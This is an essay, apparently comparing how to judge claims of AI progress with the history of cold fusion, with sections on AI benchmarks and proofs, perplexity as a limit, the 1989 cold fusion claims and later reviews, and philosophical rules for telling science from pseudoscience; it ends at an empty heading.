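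How fast AI is improving at this depends on the measure. The multiplier has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before, while the final scores still double about every 14.6 months. Diminishing returns from extra computing can explain the difference. If each doubling of computing adds one point to a score, a system that scores three points higher has achieved what would otherwise take eight times as much computing. A laboratory short of chips would care most about the multiplier, while one hoping for record results would care more about the scores.

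Every system in TasteVal was given its problem, and AI seems weaker at deciding which problems deserve attention. In August 2026 Anthropic described a test of 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research. Its model Claude Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers about which proposal was better 60 per cent of the time, compared with about 77 per cent for human researchers and 50 per cent for guessing. Newsroom America reports that METR asked AI systems to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of them useful. Inside OpenAI, agents took on more complex research work between January and August 2026 but seldom did high-level planning, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*.

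### Proofs of famous open problems

Anyone who distrusts tests can look at the problems AI has solved that people had tried and failed to solve. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which had been open since 2002. The conjecture is about how well a computer can approximate the answers to hard problems. One such problem is to divide the members of a network into two groups with as many links as possible between them. Since the 1990s computer scientists have had a fast method that guarantees at least 87.8 per cent of the highest possible number of links. The conjecture implies that guaranteeing even slightly more is NP-hard, so a fast way to do it would give a fast way to solve every problem in NP.

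A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, made with AI, appeared in November 2026. The hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, describes how regularly the prime numbers are spread among the whole numbers. Many mathematicians considered it the most important open problem in mathematics.

These results avoid two weaknesses of tests. No AI could have memorised the answers, because the problems were unsolved. Mathematicians had chosen the problems long before today's AI companies existed, so no developer could adjust the target after seeing the result. The proofs are strong evidence against the view that AI only recombines known techniques. In *The Mathocalypse* (October 2026), Scott Aaronson reported that Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the Unique Games Conjecture for years, said the proof contains a completely new construction.

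Developers can choose which successes to announce, and when they announce a proof, they usually don't say how many other problems the same system failed to solve. The famous proofs therefore show what AI can do at its best but give little idea of how often it does that well. A test also counts the questions a system gets wrong. Adamczewski and Bloom made their test for this reason, and gave every system the same problems and the same budget.

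### Who checks the proof?

OpenAI released its proof of the Unique Games Conjecture with a version in Lean, a language in which a computer can check mathematical proofs. To prove that the sum of two even numbers is even, for example, a mathematician first defines an even number as one that equals 2k for some whole number k. If a = 2j and b = 2k, then a + b = 2(j + k), which is even by that definition. Lean's checker compares every step with a small set of logical rules and rejects the proof if any step breaks them. It is just as reliable on a proof of a million lines, which no human referee could read with the same care.

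The checker does not test whether the theorem means what people think it means. If the mathematician had mistyped her definition as k instead of 2k, every whole number would count as even, and Lean would accept a correct proof of a useless statement. People who know the subject therefore still have to read the definitions and the final statement, and check that the proof uses no unwanted assumptions. This is far less work than reading the whole proof.

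The definitions are much harder to judge when a theorem comes from physics. On 26 October 2026 OpenAI released a computer-checked AI proof about Yang–Mills theory, which describes the particles that carry the strong nuclear force. Physicists had used the theory for decades without a proof that its quantum version makes mathematical sense. OpenAI's model proved that it does in four dimensions, for the theory without matter. A committee of five outside experts accepted the proof in November. The result is half of a Millennium Prize problem, for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars. The other half, the "mass gap", requires a proof that the theory's lightest particle has a mass above zero. Dan Kagan-Kans reported in *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution* that it was still open in late November.

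In *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, 2026), the committee also criticised the proof for not properly crediting the earlier human work behind it. The lack of credit doesn't affect whether the theorem is true, but if people had already supplied the main ideas, the proof is weaker evidence that AI can find such ideas itself.

In September 2026 Anthropic announced that about 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system resembling CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that biologists use to edit genes. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, called it "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude. CNN reported that October, in *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*,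 that he did not allege deliberate copying. He thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested. Anthropic told The New York Times, for *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?*, that it had not trained Claude on users' conversations and that its biology team could not read them.

As of early October, nobody knew what the enzymes do. Other biologists can look for them in the same databases, and laboratory experiments may show their function. But repeating the search would not show who had the idea. An outsider would need the instructions people gave the agents and a record of what the model was trained on to determine that. Until Anthropic publishes these, the finding is reasonable evidence that AI agents can search large databases quickly, but weak evidence that they can make discoveries without human direction.

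### Solving problems and understanding them

On 11 September 2026, before the Unique Games and Riemann proofs, 25 Fields Medal winners published the declaration *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. Terence Tao and the other signatories accepted that AI can solve major problems, but they objected to companies treating famous problems as a benchmark. They said this harms mathematics because solving a problem is only a proxy for the real goal of understanding.

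A proxy is something people measure because it usually goes along with what they want. When mathematicians had to solve problems themselves, solutions usually came with understanding. Andrew Wiles proved Fermat's Last Theorem in the 1990s by linking two distant areas of mathematics, and other mathematicians have used the link far more than the theorem. If a machine produces a proof that nobody can follow, mathematicians gain the theorem but may miss a link like that one. Moshkovitz's reaction to the Unique Games proof suggests that an AI proof can also contain ideas worth learning, but someone still has to take the time to learn them.

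The signatories were worried about mathematics, but an investor has a similar problem in judging what a great proof shows about an AI. A person who could prove the Riemann hypothesis could almost certainly also learn accounting, run a small project and notice when a client's instructions made no sense. With people, one exceptional ability is good evidence of many ordinary ones. An AI can have the exceptional ability without the ordinary ones, especially in mathematics, where a computer can check its practice answers. A great proof therefore shows less about an AI's general ability than the same proof would about a person's. It is better evidence about other work that a computer can check, such as finding errors in software, and some of that work is valuable.

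### Perplexity as a yardstick

On 30 November 2026, OpenAI leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman suggested that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and raise each limit only after showing that their safeguards are adequate. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) reports that their suggested yardstick, from OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, is perplexity, a measure that involves no tasks.

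Perplexity measures how well a language model predicts text. The model reads a passage one word or part of a word at a time and gives a probability to each possible next piece. If the pieces that actually follow had probabilities p₁ to p_N, then

perplexity = 1 ÷ (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(1/N)

Suppose a model gave the four pieces of a short passage the probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/4. Their product is 1/256, so their geometric mean is the fourth root of that, 1/4. The perplexity is the reciprocal of this mean, 4, which is the same uncertainty as choosing each time between four equally likely pieces. A perfect predictor would have a perplexity of 1, but no model could reach this on ordinary writing, because writers are not fully predictable.

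Perplexity is a useful measure because it is quick to calculate and needs no human marker. It changes smoothly, so it would not suddenly run out of room to measure progress, as FrontierMath did. Predicting text well also takes many kinds of knowledge. For example, working out who committed the crime helps in predicting the last line of a detective story.

Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's perplexity figures and offered to work with OpenAI, but argued that perplexity fails to measure much of what makes models capable. After a model has learned to predict text, its developers use reinforcement learning to teach it to plan, use tools and correct its mistakes. It can become much better at these without becoming better at predicting text. Kaplan also warned that a limit on perplexity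 would lead companies to use more reinforcement learning, because the limit would not cover abilities gained that way.

His other objection was that perplexity is easy to game. Even an honest company could change the figure by dividing text differently. If one model treats a word as a single piece and gives it a probability of 1/4, its perplexity for that word is 4. If another splits the word in two and gives each half a probability of 1/2, the whole word still has a probability of 1/4, but the model's perplexity is 2. Companies could fix this by counting per letter and testing every model on the same secret text. The problem of missing abilities is harder to fix and more serious for a safety limit.

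### Which measures have an end point?

A scientific gain of 1 means the same thing for every fusion machine, and a plant must pass it before it can sell electricity. The measures of AI compare poorly with this:

| Measure | Fixed end point | Link to transformative AI |
|---|---|---|
| Time horizon | None | Longer tasks cover more jobs, but no known length marks the change |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | 100 per cent | None beyond mathematics |
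| TasteVal | None, though 1 marks the best expert tested | AI that chooses good experiments could speed up AI research |
| A named open problem | A proof or disproof | Depends on the problem |
| Perplexity | A lowest possible value, which nobody knows | No known value marks the change |

The AGI score of Hendrycks and colleagues has an end point tied to a goal, but that goal is AGI rather than transformative AI. Only measurements of AI's effect on society are certain to be about transformative AI, and these come too late to serve as a warning.

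The most useful early measure is probably how much AI speeds up AI research, because a large enough effect could bring the other changes quickly. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published in November 2026, studied this. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, its main finding was that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with an uncertainty range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's own contribution probably explained most of the increase.

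AI progress could double in speed for a while whether Eth and Davidson's r, the return on research effort, is above or below 1, so a doubling would not show that progress can sustain itself. Finding out whether r is above 1 requires measuring research effort as well as results, which outsiders cannot do from METR's report. Anthropic let METR see its internal evidence but removed from the report most of what METR had found most informative, saying that it could help other developers move faster. By contrast, the British team that checked the T-3 tokamak used its own laser, and other physicists could study the results.

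## Failed replication: how cold fusion collapsed

Cold fusion looked much easier to check than a tokamak or an AI company's private records, because many chemistry departments already owned the parts for the cell. Anyone judging the claim in the spring of 1989 could expect other laboratories to settle it within months. Their results cast serious doubt on it, but the best argument against it came from comparing two numbers that Fleischmann and Pons had reported themselves.

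### The spring of 1989

The University of Utah announced the discovery at a press conference on 23 March, before any journal had published it. The university said in its press release that the discovery would be "relatively easy" to turn into a technology for producing heat and power, according to the Energy Research Advisory Board's *Cold Fusion Research* (1989), an expert panel's report to the US Department of Energy.

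In the Utah cell, an electric current split heavy water, which contained a lithium compound to help it conduct. Oxygen bubbled off a platinum wire, and deuterium collected at the palladium electrode, which absorbs large amounts of hydrogen. Fleischmann and Pons thought the palladium packed the deuterium nuclei tightly enough for some to fuse. In their paper, published on 10 April, they described nine cells and reported between 5 and 111 per cent more heat than they could account for.

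Chemists and physicists tried to repeat the experiment within hours of the announcement, though they knew very little about it. AIP's *Fusion in a Flask*, a news report from that December, describes researchers working out the size of the cell from newspaper photographs. A group at Caltech guessed wrongly what Fleischmann and Pons had dissolved in the heavy water. Fleischmann and Pons had also sent a paper to Nature, but when the editor asked for more details, they said they were too busy and withdrew it.

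Anyone judging cold fusion in April should have given little weight to the first failed replications, which may have used poor copies of the cell, and no more weight to the first reported successes. A group at Texas A&M University announced on 11 April that it had confirmed the excess heat, but retracted the result when members of the panel visited in June.

Politicians acted before there was good evidence for cold fusion. Utah's legislature voted $5 million for cold fusion research in April, and the state used it to set up a National Cold Fusion Institute, which closed in 1991. On 26 April the university's president, Chase Peterson, told a US congressional committee that $25 million to $40 million would be an appropriate federal contribution to a $100 million institute in Utah. The committee had recently considered moving $5 million from magnetic fusion to cold fusion but decided against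 it. Fleischmann and Pons said they had spent $100,000 of their own money over the previous five years.

### Comparing the heat with the neutrons

Two fusing deuterium nuclei have two protons and two neutrons between them, and physicists had seen them combine in only three ways. The panel listed the energy that each reaction releases and how often it must happen to produce one watt of heat:

| Products | Energy (MeV) | Reactions per second for one watt |
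|---|---|---|
| Helium-3 and a neutron | 3.27 | 1.9 × 10¹² |
| Tritium and a proton | 4.03 | 1.5 × 10¹² |
| Helium-4 and a gamma ray | 23.85 | 2.6 × 10¹¹ |

The last column follows from the energy each reaction releases. One MeV is 1.6 × 10⁻¹³ joules, so the first reaction releases 5.2 × 10⁻¹³ joules. A watt is one joule per second, so producing one watt takes 1 ÷ (5.2 × 10⁻¹³), or about 1.9 × 10¹², reactions per second.

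In experiments, the first two reactions happen about equally often, and the third only about once in ten million times. A cell producing one watt by fusion should therefore produce roughly 10¹² atoms of tritium or helium and about 900 billion neutrons every second. Fleischmann and Pons had reported about a billion times fewer neutrons than their heat required. Anyone standing next to an unshielded cell that produced a watt this way would have received a fatal dose of radiation within hours.

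This check needed no new theory, because it did not depend on how the nuclei had overcome their repulsion. It compared two of the chemists' own results, using only the energy and products of each reaction, which physicists had measured in accelerators for decades. Once the neutron figure was public, a funder with a nuclear physicist to consult could have done the check in an afternoon, without building a cell.

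Even the report of a few neutrons turned out to be a mistake. Fleischmann and Pons had inferred the neutrons from gamma rays, which are produced when the surrounding water absorbs neutrons. A group at MIT pointed out that the peak in the published gamma-ray graph was narrower than that type of detector could produce. Physicists at the University of Utah later monitored several running cells in Pons's laboratory for 67 hours and found no neutrons above the natural background.

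Fleischmann and Pons knew that they had detected too few neutrons to explain the heat they measured. They wrote that most of the energy came from "a hitherto unknown nuclear process or processes". An unknown process might produce few neutrons, so the Energy Research Advisory Board considered what other products it would have to leave behind.

Suppose that every fusion made tritium and a proton. The tritium nuclei would start out moving fast enough for some to fuse with nearby deuterium, releasing about 100 million neutrons a second for each watt, which experimenters would easily have detected. Tritium would also have built up in the cell. One cell reportedly gave off 35 watts of unexplained heat for 90 minutes, but afterwards it contained no more tritium than ordinary electrolysis would leave.

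Some supporters proposed instead that every fusion reaction made helium-4 and released its energy into the metal as heat, without a gamma ray. That would explain the missing radiation, but the reactions would still have produced detectable helium. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory examined palladium wires from Texas A&M that had supposedly produced about 40 milliwatts for 100 hours. At 23.85 MeV per reaction, the wires should have made about 4 × 10¹⁵ atoms of helium-4. The laboratory found none, using a method that could have detected as few as 5 × 10⁸ atoms.

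Finding helium would not by itself have proved that fusion had occurred, because air contains helium. In the late 1920s the German scientists Fritz Paneth and Kurt Peters reported that palladium had turned hydrogen into helium at room temperature, then acknowledged that their helium had come from the air.

The check showed that any extra heat from the cells did not come from a kind of deuterium fusion that physicists had observed, though it could not rule out the heat itself. To keep the fusion explanation, supporters had to assume both that nuclei fused vastly more often than theory allowed and that this fusion produced different products. The panel considered the two assumptions equally surprising.

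### How a cell can seem to make heat

The panel also examined the heat itself. Measuring heat is called calorimetry, and it is harder than it sounds when the excess is a small difference between two large numbers. Most of the cells that seemed to produce excess heat were open, so the gases could escape. Experimenters calculated:

excess heat = heat measured + (1.53 × I) − electrical power supplied

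Here I is the current in amperes. Splitting heavy water uses 1.53 watts per ampere, and this energy leaves the cell with the gases, so the experimenter has to add it back.

The formula assumes that all the gas escapes. If some of the deuterium and oxygen recombine inside the cell, they release energy as heat, and the experimenter counts that energy twice. A cell running at 5 volts and 1 ampere receives 5 watts, of which 1.53 should leave with the gas and 3.47 should appear as heat. If half the gas recombines, the cell gives off another 0.77 watts of heat, and the experimenter reports an excess of 15 per cent of the input power.

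Apart from Utah's, the published positive results showed excess heat of 2 to 30 per cent. Only two of the nine Utah cells gave more excess heat than complete recombination could explain, and those only slightly more. Platinum and palladium both help the gases recombine, and in a surprising number of experiments some of the metal stuck out above the liquid. Many groups guarded against the problem by measuring how much gas came out. A closed cell was the better solution, because all the gas recombines inside it and no correction is needed. Most groups that used closed cells found no excess heat.

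Calibration was another weak point. To convert a cell's temperature into watts, experimenters switched on a small heater inside it and measured how much warmer the cell became. Many then assumed that each extra watt raised the temperature by the same amount at every power level. A hotter cell tends to lose heat more readily, so this assumption led them to overestimate the heat the cell produced. The panel judged that a calibration error of a few per cent would invalidate nearly all the reports of excess heat.

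The signals were also small. In several laboratories the whole effect was about half a degree, which a temperature sensor registered as 20 millionths of a volt. Few groups estimated how large their errors might be. They could have checked for many errors by running the same cell with ordinary water as a control, but the panel found no positive report that used about as many control cells as test cells.

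A few laboratories described bursts of heat too large for calibration errors to explain, including some that boiled the liquid. The panel called these bursts "mysterious and perplexing", and had received no written account of one. One laboratory that had reported such bursts saw no more after it changed to closed cells and better instruments.

### Why failures did not settle it

The panel listed 5 groups with published or submitted results showing excess heat and 13 with none. Among unpublished reports, 11 groups had seen excess heat or bursts in some cells and 13 had not. In total, 16 groups had positive results and 26 did not, a majority too small to settle the question by count alone.

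Other facts were stronger evidence than the count. Panel members visited six laboratories and never saw a cell that was claimed to be producing excess heat at the time. When a group with a positive result gave its cells or materials to another laboratory, the second laboratory usually could not confirm the effect. The T-3 tokamak had passed this kind of test in 1969, when visitors measured its temperature for themselves.

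Even the strongest supporters of cold fusion agreed that the effect came and went for unknown reasons, so they could answer any failed replication by saying that the cell had not been working. The sociologist Harry Collins calls this problem the experimenter's regress. People judge whether an experiment was done properly by whether it gave the right result, but in a new field the right result is what is in dispute.

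Supporters suggested that the failed cells had the wrong palladium, too little current or not enough time. The panel checked these explanations against the records. Some groups had reported excess heat with palladium from several suppliers and with currents as low as 8 milliamperes per square centimetre, while others had used far higher currents and found nothing. Some positive cells had started within hours. A palladium rod a millimetre thick fills with deuterium in about two hours, so slow filling could not easily explain why other cells supposedly needed weeks. The panel found no clear difference between the positive cells and the failed ones.

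Supporters could still blame a failed replication on an impurity that nobody had considered. Such an excuse is reasonable once, because new experiments often fail for mundane reasons. It weakens their case when they cannot turn it into a procedure that makes the next cell work.

The claim about LK-99 was easier to settle than cold fusion. In July 2023 a team in South Korea announced that this compound of lead, copper, phosphorus and oxygen carried electricity without resistance at room temperature and normal pressure. They posted the recipe online, and within about a month most specialists had rejected the claim. Many laboratories had failed to replicate it, and researchers had found what caused the original signs. The samples contained copper sulphide, whose resistance drops sharply at about 104 °C, almost exactly where the Korean team had seen a drop. Ordinary magnetism could explain why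 some flakes partly floated above a magnet. A German group then grew pure crystals of LK-99 and found that they were insulators, so supporters could hardly blame the failed replications on badly made samples. In 1989, by contrast, the cold fusion panel could list errors that might have produced excess heat, but it could not show which had occurred in each cell.

### The panel's verdict

The full Energy Research Advisory Board approved the panel's report on 8 November 1989. The panel found no convincing evidence that cold fusion would become a useful source of energy, or that the reported heat came from a nuclear process. It recommended against special funding and against any research centre for cold fusion, which Utah had asked for. But it was sympathetic to "modest support for carefully focused and cooperative experiments" through the usual channels.

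Norman Ramsey, a co-chairman who had just won the Nobel Prize in Physics, strongly influenced the second part. On the last day he persuaded the panel to add a preamble, which he mostly wrote. It said that nobody could yet state categorically that all the claims had been proved or disproved, and that even one short but genuine period of cold fusion would be revolutionary. The panel had called the evidence "not persuasive", and Ramsey told AIP that this did not mean the claim was untrue.

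The two parts are consistent. A $100 million institute made sense only if the effect was probably real, and the missing neutrons and helium made that very unlikely. A small experiment made sense if it could show where the reported heat came from. The panel said such an experiment needed closed cells, well-understood materials, exchanges of materials between laboratories, and a search for heat and fusion products in the same cell at the same time. Most groups that reported excess heat had not done that combined search. By then, American laboratories had spent tens of millions of dollars.

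### The second review

Most scientists lost interest in cold fusion, but Physics Today's *DOE Warms to Cold Fusion* reported that perhaps several hundred worldwide were still working on it. In late 2003 a group of them asked the Department of Energy to look again. They said that researchers could now reproduce the heat at will under the proper conditions, and that the cells made helium-4 in amounts that matched the heat. If true, this would have answered the main objections of 1989.

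The Department of Energy asked 18 scientists to judge the evidence for cold fusion, and nine of them spent a day hearing from six research groups. Its *Report of the Review of Low Energy Nuclear Reactions* (2004) says the reviewers split about evenly on whether the cells produced excess power. Two-thirds of those who commented did not find the evidence for nuclear reactions conclusive, one found it convincing, and the rest were somewhat convinced.

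The even split over heat was weak evidence of progress, because most reviewers on both sides said that the effect was not repeatable and had not grown in more than a decade. The helium results were also weak. The researchers had detected helium-4 in only 5 of 16 cells that were supposedly producing heat, usually at levels close to the natural background, and some reviewers suspected that it came from the air.

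The recommendations hardly changed. No reviewer wanted a special federal programme, but nearly all thought that agencies should consider well-designed individual proposals. In Scientific American's *Back to Square One*, the physicist Peter Hagelstein, one of those who requested the review, said that the report played down the reviewers' optimism and disputed its count of their opinions. He also said that cold fusion proposals would have to compete for money from programmes that could reject them as belonging to another field. Asked by the magazine, James Decker, a senior official at the department, said he thought it "may be a fair comment" that nothing had changed since 1989.

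### Google looks again

In 2015 Google began funding a new investigation of cold fusion. It spent $10 million on a team of about 30 researchers at several universities and a national laboratory, who worked without publicity until they had results. *Revisiting the cold case of cold fusion* (Berlinguette, Munday and colleagues, 2019) reported no evidence of the effect.

Physics World's *‘Cold case’ of cold fusion reopened by Google-funded scientists* (2019) describes three lines of work. One followed up Italian claims that metal powders give off extra energy when heated in hydrogen. The team built and tested several calorimeters and found no excess heat in 420 samples of nickel powder. Another group repeated a 1990s experiment in which Los Alamos researchers had driven deuterium into palladium and reported tritium. They ran it for weeks at a time and saw no extra tritium.

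The third line of work was closest to the Utah experiment and had the least conclusive result. Supporters had long said that fusion starts only when palladium holds at least 0.875 atoms of hydrogen or deuterium for each atom of metal, compared with the usual 0.7 or so. The team passed that level only twice in several dozen attempts. It had tested the nickel claim thoroughly, but it barely reached the conditions that supporters of the palladium claim considered necessary. ITER's *Cold fusion* (2019), an article on the tokamak project's website, reported that Google had found "no evidence whatsoever" for cold fusion, but the team thought its work left the possibility open.

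### The 2025 experiment

Curtis Berlinguette, the Canadian chemist who had helped lead the Google work, moved on to a different experiment. In August 2025 the University of British Columbia (2025) announced that his team had used electrochemistry to raise the rate of deuterium fusion by 15 per cent, a result published in Nature. Newspaper readers could easily have mistaken this for a belated success for Fleischmann and Pons.

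The apparatus, called the Thunderbird Reactor, is a small particle accelerator that fires deuterium ions at one side of a piece of palladium. Some of the ions hit deuterium already in the metal and fuse with it, much as in experiments from the 1930s. The team counted the neutrons until the rate levelled off. Then they switched on an electrochemical cell on the other side of the palladium, which pushed more deuterium into the metal, and the neutron count rose by 15 per cent on average.

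The accelerator supplies the energy to overcome the repulsion between nuclei, and the extra deuterium gives the incoming ions more targets. Fleischmann and Pons used no beam and claimed that fusion happened by itself. The science writer Philip Ball therefore argues in *Has the case for fusion gone cold?* that the result does not show their claim had any merit. Berlinguette says in *The Thunderbird Reactor* that the device is a tool for studying fusion and does not generate energy.

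According to Nature Asia, the reactor produces about a billionth of a watt from an input of 15 watts. By the arithmetic used in 1989, that is around 1,700 fusions a second. No calorimeter used in the cold fusion experiments could have measured so little heat, but a neutron counter detected the reactions easily. This is why the lack of neutrons counted so heavily against the Utah cells, which had supposedly produced billions of times more power.

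The experiment is good evidence for a much smaller claim, that electrochemistry can raise the rate of a fusion reaction already under way. Physics World's *Electrochemical loading boosts deuterium fusion in a palladium target* (2025) quotes the materials scientist Jennifer Dionne, who was not on the team, calling the finding "either completely obvious or completely counter-intuitive", depending on how one looks at it. Feldman (2026), in *Nuclear fusion persists at ultralow energies inside metal foils*, reports another experiment suggesting that deuterium's surroundings affect how it fuses.

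### Was the dismissal premature?

The philosopher Huw Price has argued for years that scientists dismissed cold fusion too quickly. In *Gatekeeping*, Messinger, Metzler and Price (2026) call it one of the most public cases in modern science of gatekeeping, in which established scientists keep a subject out of respectable research. Price told Quanta Magazine's *Is There Anything Left in the Dream of Cold Fusion?* (2026) that scientists have been too quick to dismiss both cold fusion and criticism of that dismissal. A journal had just rejected his paper on the subject.

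*Risk and Scientific Reputation* (Price, 2022) is mainly about warnings of catastrophe from new technology. Price uses cold fusion to show how scientists' fear for their reputations works, and argues that this fear may lead them to miss a true but unconventional warning, which could do enormous harm. The same reasoning applies to missing a cheap source of energy, and it is a fair argument for a few inexpensive experiments. But it can't justify much more, because every promise of limitless energy has an enormous possible benefit, and a funder needs some evidence to choose between them.

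Berlinguette has a more specific reason. He thinks nobody has yet convincingly created and thoroughly studied the conditions in which cold fusion is supposed to happen. The Google team's trouble with loading palladium supports him. But Fleischmann and Pons said they had already seen the effect with simple equipment. Their 1989 claim is harder to believe if the effect needs conditions that a well-funded team could hardly reach in four years.

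The opposite view is that scientists gave the claim a fair hearing and it failed. They already accepted one kind of low-temperature fusion, so they were not simply prejudiced against the idea. A muon is a particle like an electron but 207 times as heavy, and when it replaces an electron in a deuterium molecule, it pulls the nuclei close enough to fuse. Physicists accept this process because experiments reproduce it reliably, although making the muons takes more energy than the fusion releases. In palladium, by contrast, deuterium nuclei sit at least 0.17 nanometres apart, more than twice as far as in the molecules of ordinary deuterium gas, which does not fuse noticeably.

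Cold fusion's lack of progress also counts against it. When researchers find a real effect, they usually learn to make it larger and more reliable, as tokamak teams did in the decades after T-3. The 2004 reviewers saw no such improvement after 15 years of work, and several thought they would learn little from more experiments of the same kind.

Both sides are partly right. Scientists were justified in quickly rejecting the claim that the Utah cells got their heat from fusion, because the comparison of heat with neutrons was decisive in the spring of 1989 and no later experiment has overturned it. But many of them went further than the panel and treated the whole subject as disreputable. Berlinguette believes that Canada's government funded no work on it for about 30 years. This dismissal probably delayed some useful research on how metals hold hydrogen. There is little sign that it delayed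 a new source of energy, since the research Google funded did not find one, and neither, so far, has a $10 million programme that the US government began in 2022.

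## Rules for telling science from pseudoscience

After 1989 many scientists treated cold fusion as pseudoscience. If a general rule could identify pseudoscience by its form, a funder could reject such a claim without consulting a nuclear physicist or waiting for anyone to repeat the experiment. Philosophers call the search for such a rule the demarcation problem. Karl Popper proposed the best-known answer.

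### Popper's test

Popper said he began thinking in 1919 about how to tell science from pseudoscience. That year astronomers photographed stars during an eclipse and found that the Sun's gravity bent their light about as much as Albert Einstein had predicted. A different result would have counted heavily against Einstein's theory. Pigliucci's *The Demarcation Problem* retells Popper's contrasting story about the psychologist Alfred Adler. When Popper described a child's case to him, Adler immediately explained it with his theory of inferiority feelings, though he had never seen the child. Popper concluded that a scientific statement must be falsifiable, meaning that some possible observation would contradict it.

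Popper's test works badly for technological goals. "Someone can build a fusion power station" means that at least one workable design exists. A single working station would prove it, but a failed design rules out only itself, so supporters can always propose another. The sceptic's claim that nobody will ever build one is falsifiable, because one success would refute it. Taken literally, the test therefore counts the sceptic's claim as scientific and the supporter's as unscientific, even though both are about whether the same thing can be built. A law of nature can sometimes rule out every design at once, as the conservation of energy does for perpetual-motion machines, but no known law rules out fusion power or AGI.

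Supporters can make their claim falsifiable by limiting it. "This tokamak will reach a Q of 1 by the end of 2028" can be proved false because it specifies the machine, the measurement and the date. But when a limited claim fails, the goal may still be achievable. Laser fusion took 2,000 times the energy that John Nuckolls had predicted, yet the National Ignition Facility achieved ignition. A missed target is stronger evidence against a plan, or against the judgement of the people who made it, than against the goal.

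Popper knew that people can protect a theory after it fails. He thought that Marx's theory of history had made testable predictions, and that Marx's followers refused to give it up when these turned out false. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Science and Pseudo-Science* (2008), he answered his critics by saying that a doctrine loses its scientific status when its promoters will not accept a refutation. But scientists are sometimes right to resist one. When Uranus strayed from the path that Newton's laws predicted, astronomers kept the laws, looked for an unseen planet that might be pulling on it, and found Neptune. (Lakatos later proposed judging such rescues by whether they predict new facts.)

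Falsifiability is also too easy a test to pass. A man selling a perpetual-motion machine passes by naming an observation that would change his mind. Cold fusion passed too, since anyone with a good calorimeter could look for the claimed heat. Most philosophers who work on separating science from pseudoscience now reject Popper's criterion, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pseudoscience and the Demarcation Problem*.

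### Laudan's case against any rule

In *The Demise of the Demarcation Problem*, Laudan (1983) argued that the search for a rule separating science from pseudoscience was a mistake. He said a good rule would have to classify clear cases correctly, such as physics and astrology, and be precise enough to apply to others. It would also have to identify a difference in how well founded the beliefs are, rather than an irrelevant one such as any difference in pay between scientists and astrologers.

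Laudan adds that the rule must give conditions that are both necessary and sufficient. With only a necessary condition, a judge could show that astrology is not a science but could not show that physics is one. A sufficient condition alone would let the judge confirm that physics is a science, but not rule out astrology.

Every proposal Laudan examined failed. Aristotle had required certainty, but by the middle of the nineteenth century most thinkers accepted that any scientific theory might need correction. Being well tested doesn't set scientific claims apart, because physicists publish untested conjectures and carpenters have excellent evidence that a mitre joint is stronger than a flush joint. Progress doesn't set science apart either, because military strategists know more than they did a century ago, while acoustics, Laudan suggests, made little or no progress between 1750 and 1780.

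Laudan thought a rule for telling science from pseudoscience was unlikely to exist because the activities we call science have too little in common, but he did not claim to have proved it impossible. He wanted people to drop the word "pseudoscience" and ask how well the evidence supports each claim.

Cold fusion shows that this is good advice. Physicists rejected the claim by comparing the reported heat with the reported neutrons, without having to decide first whether the Utah chemists were doing science. But such checks take expertise and time, and a fund with hundreds of applications needs a way to choose which to examine closely. There may also be little evidence to weigh for a distant goal.

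### Definitions by purpose and by resemblance

The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, who wrote the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy article, defends the word "pseudoscience" and defines it by the purpose of science, which is to provide the most reliable information available. A claim is pseudoscientific on this view if it meets two conditions:

- it conflicts with the most reliable current knowledge of its subject
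- it belongs to a doctrine whose main supporters present it as the most reliable knowledge of that subject

A biochemist who misreads one experiment has only made a mistake. If she runs one sloppy experiment after another and takes each as proof of the same rejected theory, she is practicing pseudoscience. Hansson thinks the difference matters because a mistaken scientist usually yields to strong arguments, while a committed promoter has ready ways to avoid them.

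A funder who has the definition still needs an expert to apply it. In *Demarcating, defining, and diagnosing pseudoscience*, Hansson (2025) objects to the word "demarcation" because it suggests a marked border, where any traveller can see which country he is in. He prefers a comparison with medicine. Most people know what a bacterial disease is, but even a specialist may struggle to tell whether a particular patient has one. Similarly, philosophers can define pseudoscience, but identifying a particular case of it takes a specialist.

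Hansson's definition is also of little help in judging many distant goals. Nobody has reliable knowledge of whether a given route will lead to AGI, so a team that tries one doesn't contradict any such knowledge. A company that told investors the question was already settled would come closer to pseudoscience.

Pigliucci answers Laudan differently, by rejecting the demand for necessary and sufficient conditions. Ludwig Wittgenstein pointed out that no such conditions define a game. Many games involve beating an opponent, but solitaire has none, and people still use the word "game" without trouble. Pigliucci thinks "science" works the same way, and he grades fields on two scales, evidence and theory. Particle physics is high on both and astrology is low on both. Many social sciences have plenty of evidence but incomplete theories, while string theory has well-developed theory but little evidence.

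Grades are more useful to a funder than a yes or no. But a new idea will usually get a low grade for evidence because nobody has worked on it yet, and the funder cannot tell from the grade whether more work would raise it. Pigliucci also admits that any way of putting numbers on the two scales would be controversial.

Boudry (2019), in *Diagnosing pseudoscience in real life (a tribute to Sven Ove Hansson)*, defends identifying pseudoscience by its symptoms. He has since argued that a theory can be wrong in countless ways, but that there are far fewer methods of making a wrong theory look well supported, and they are much the same in every field. A list of these methods could therefore serve as warning signs. It is hard to know which signs to include, and one survey of 21 published lists collected 70 criteria.

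### Langmuir's symptoms

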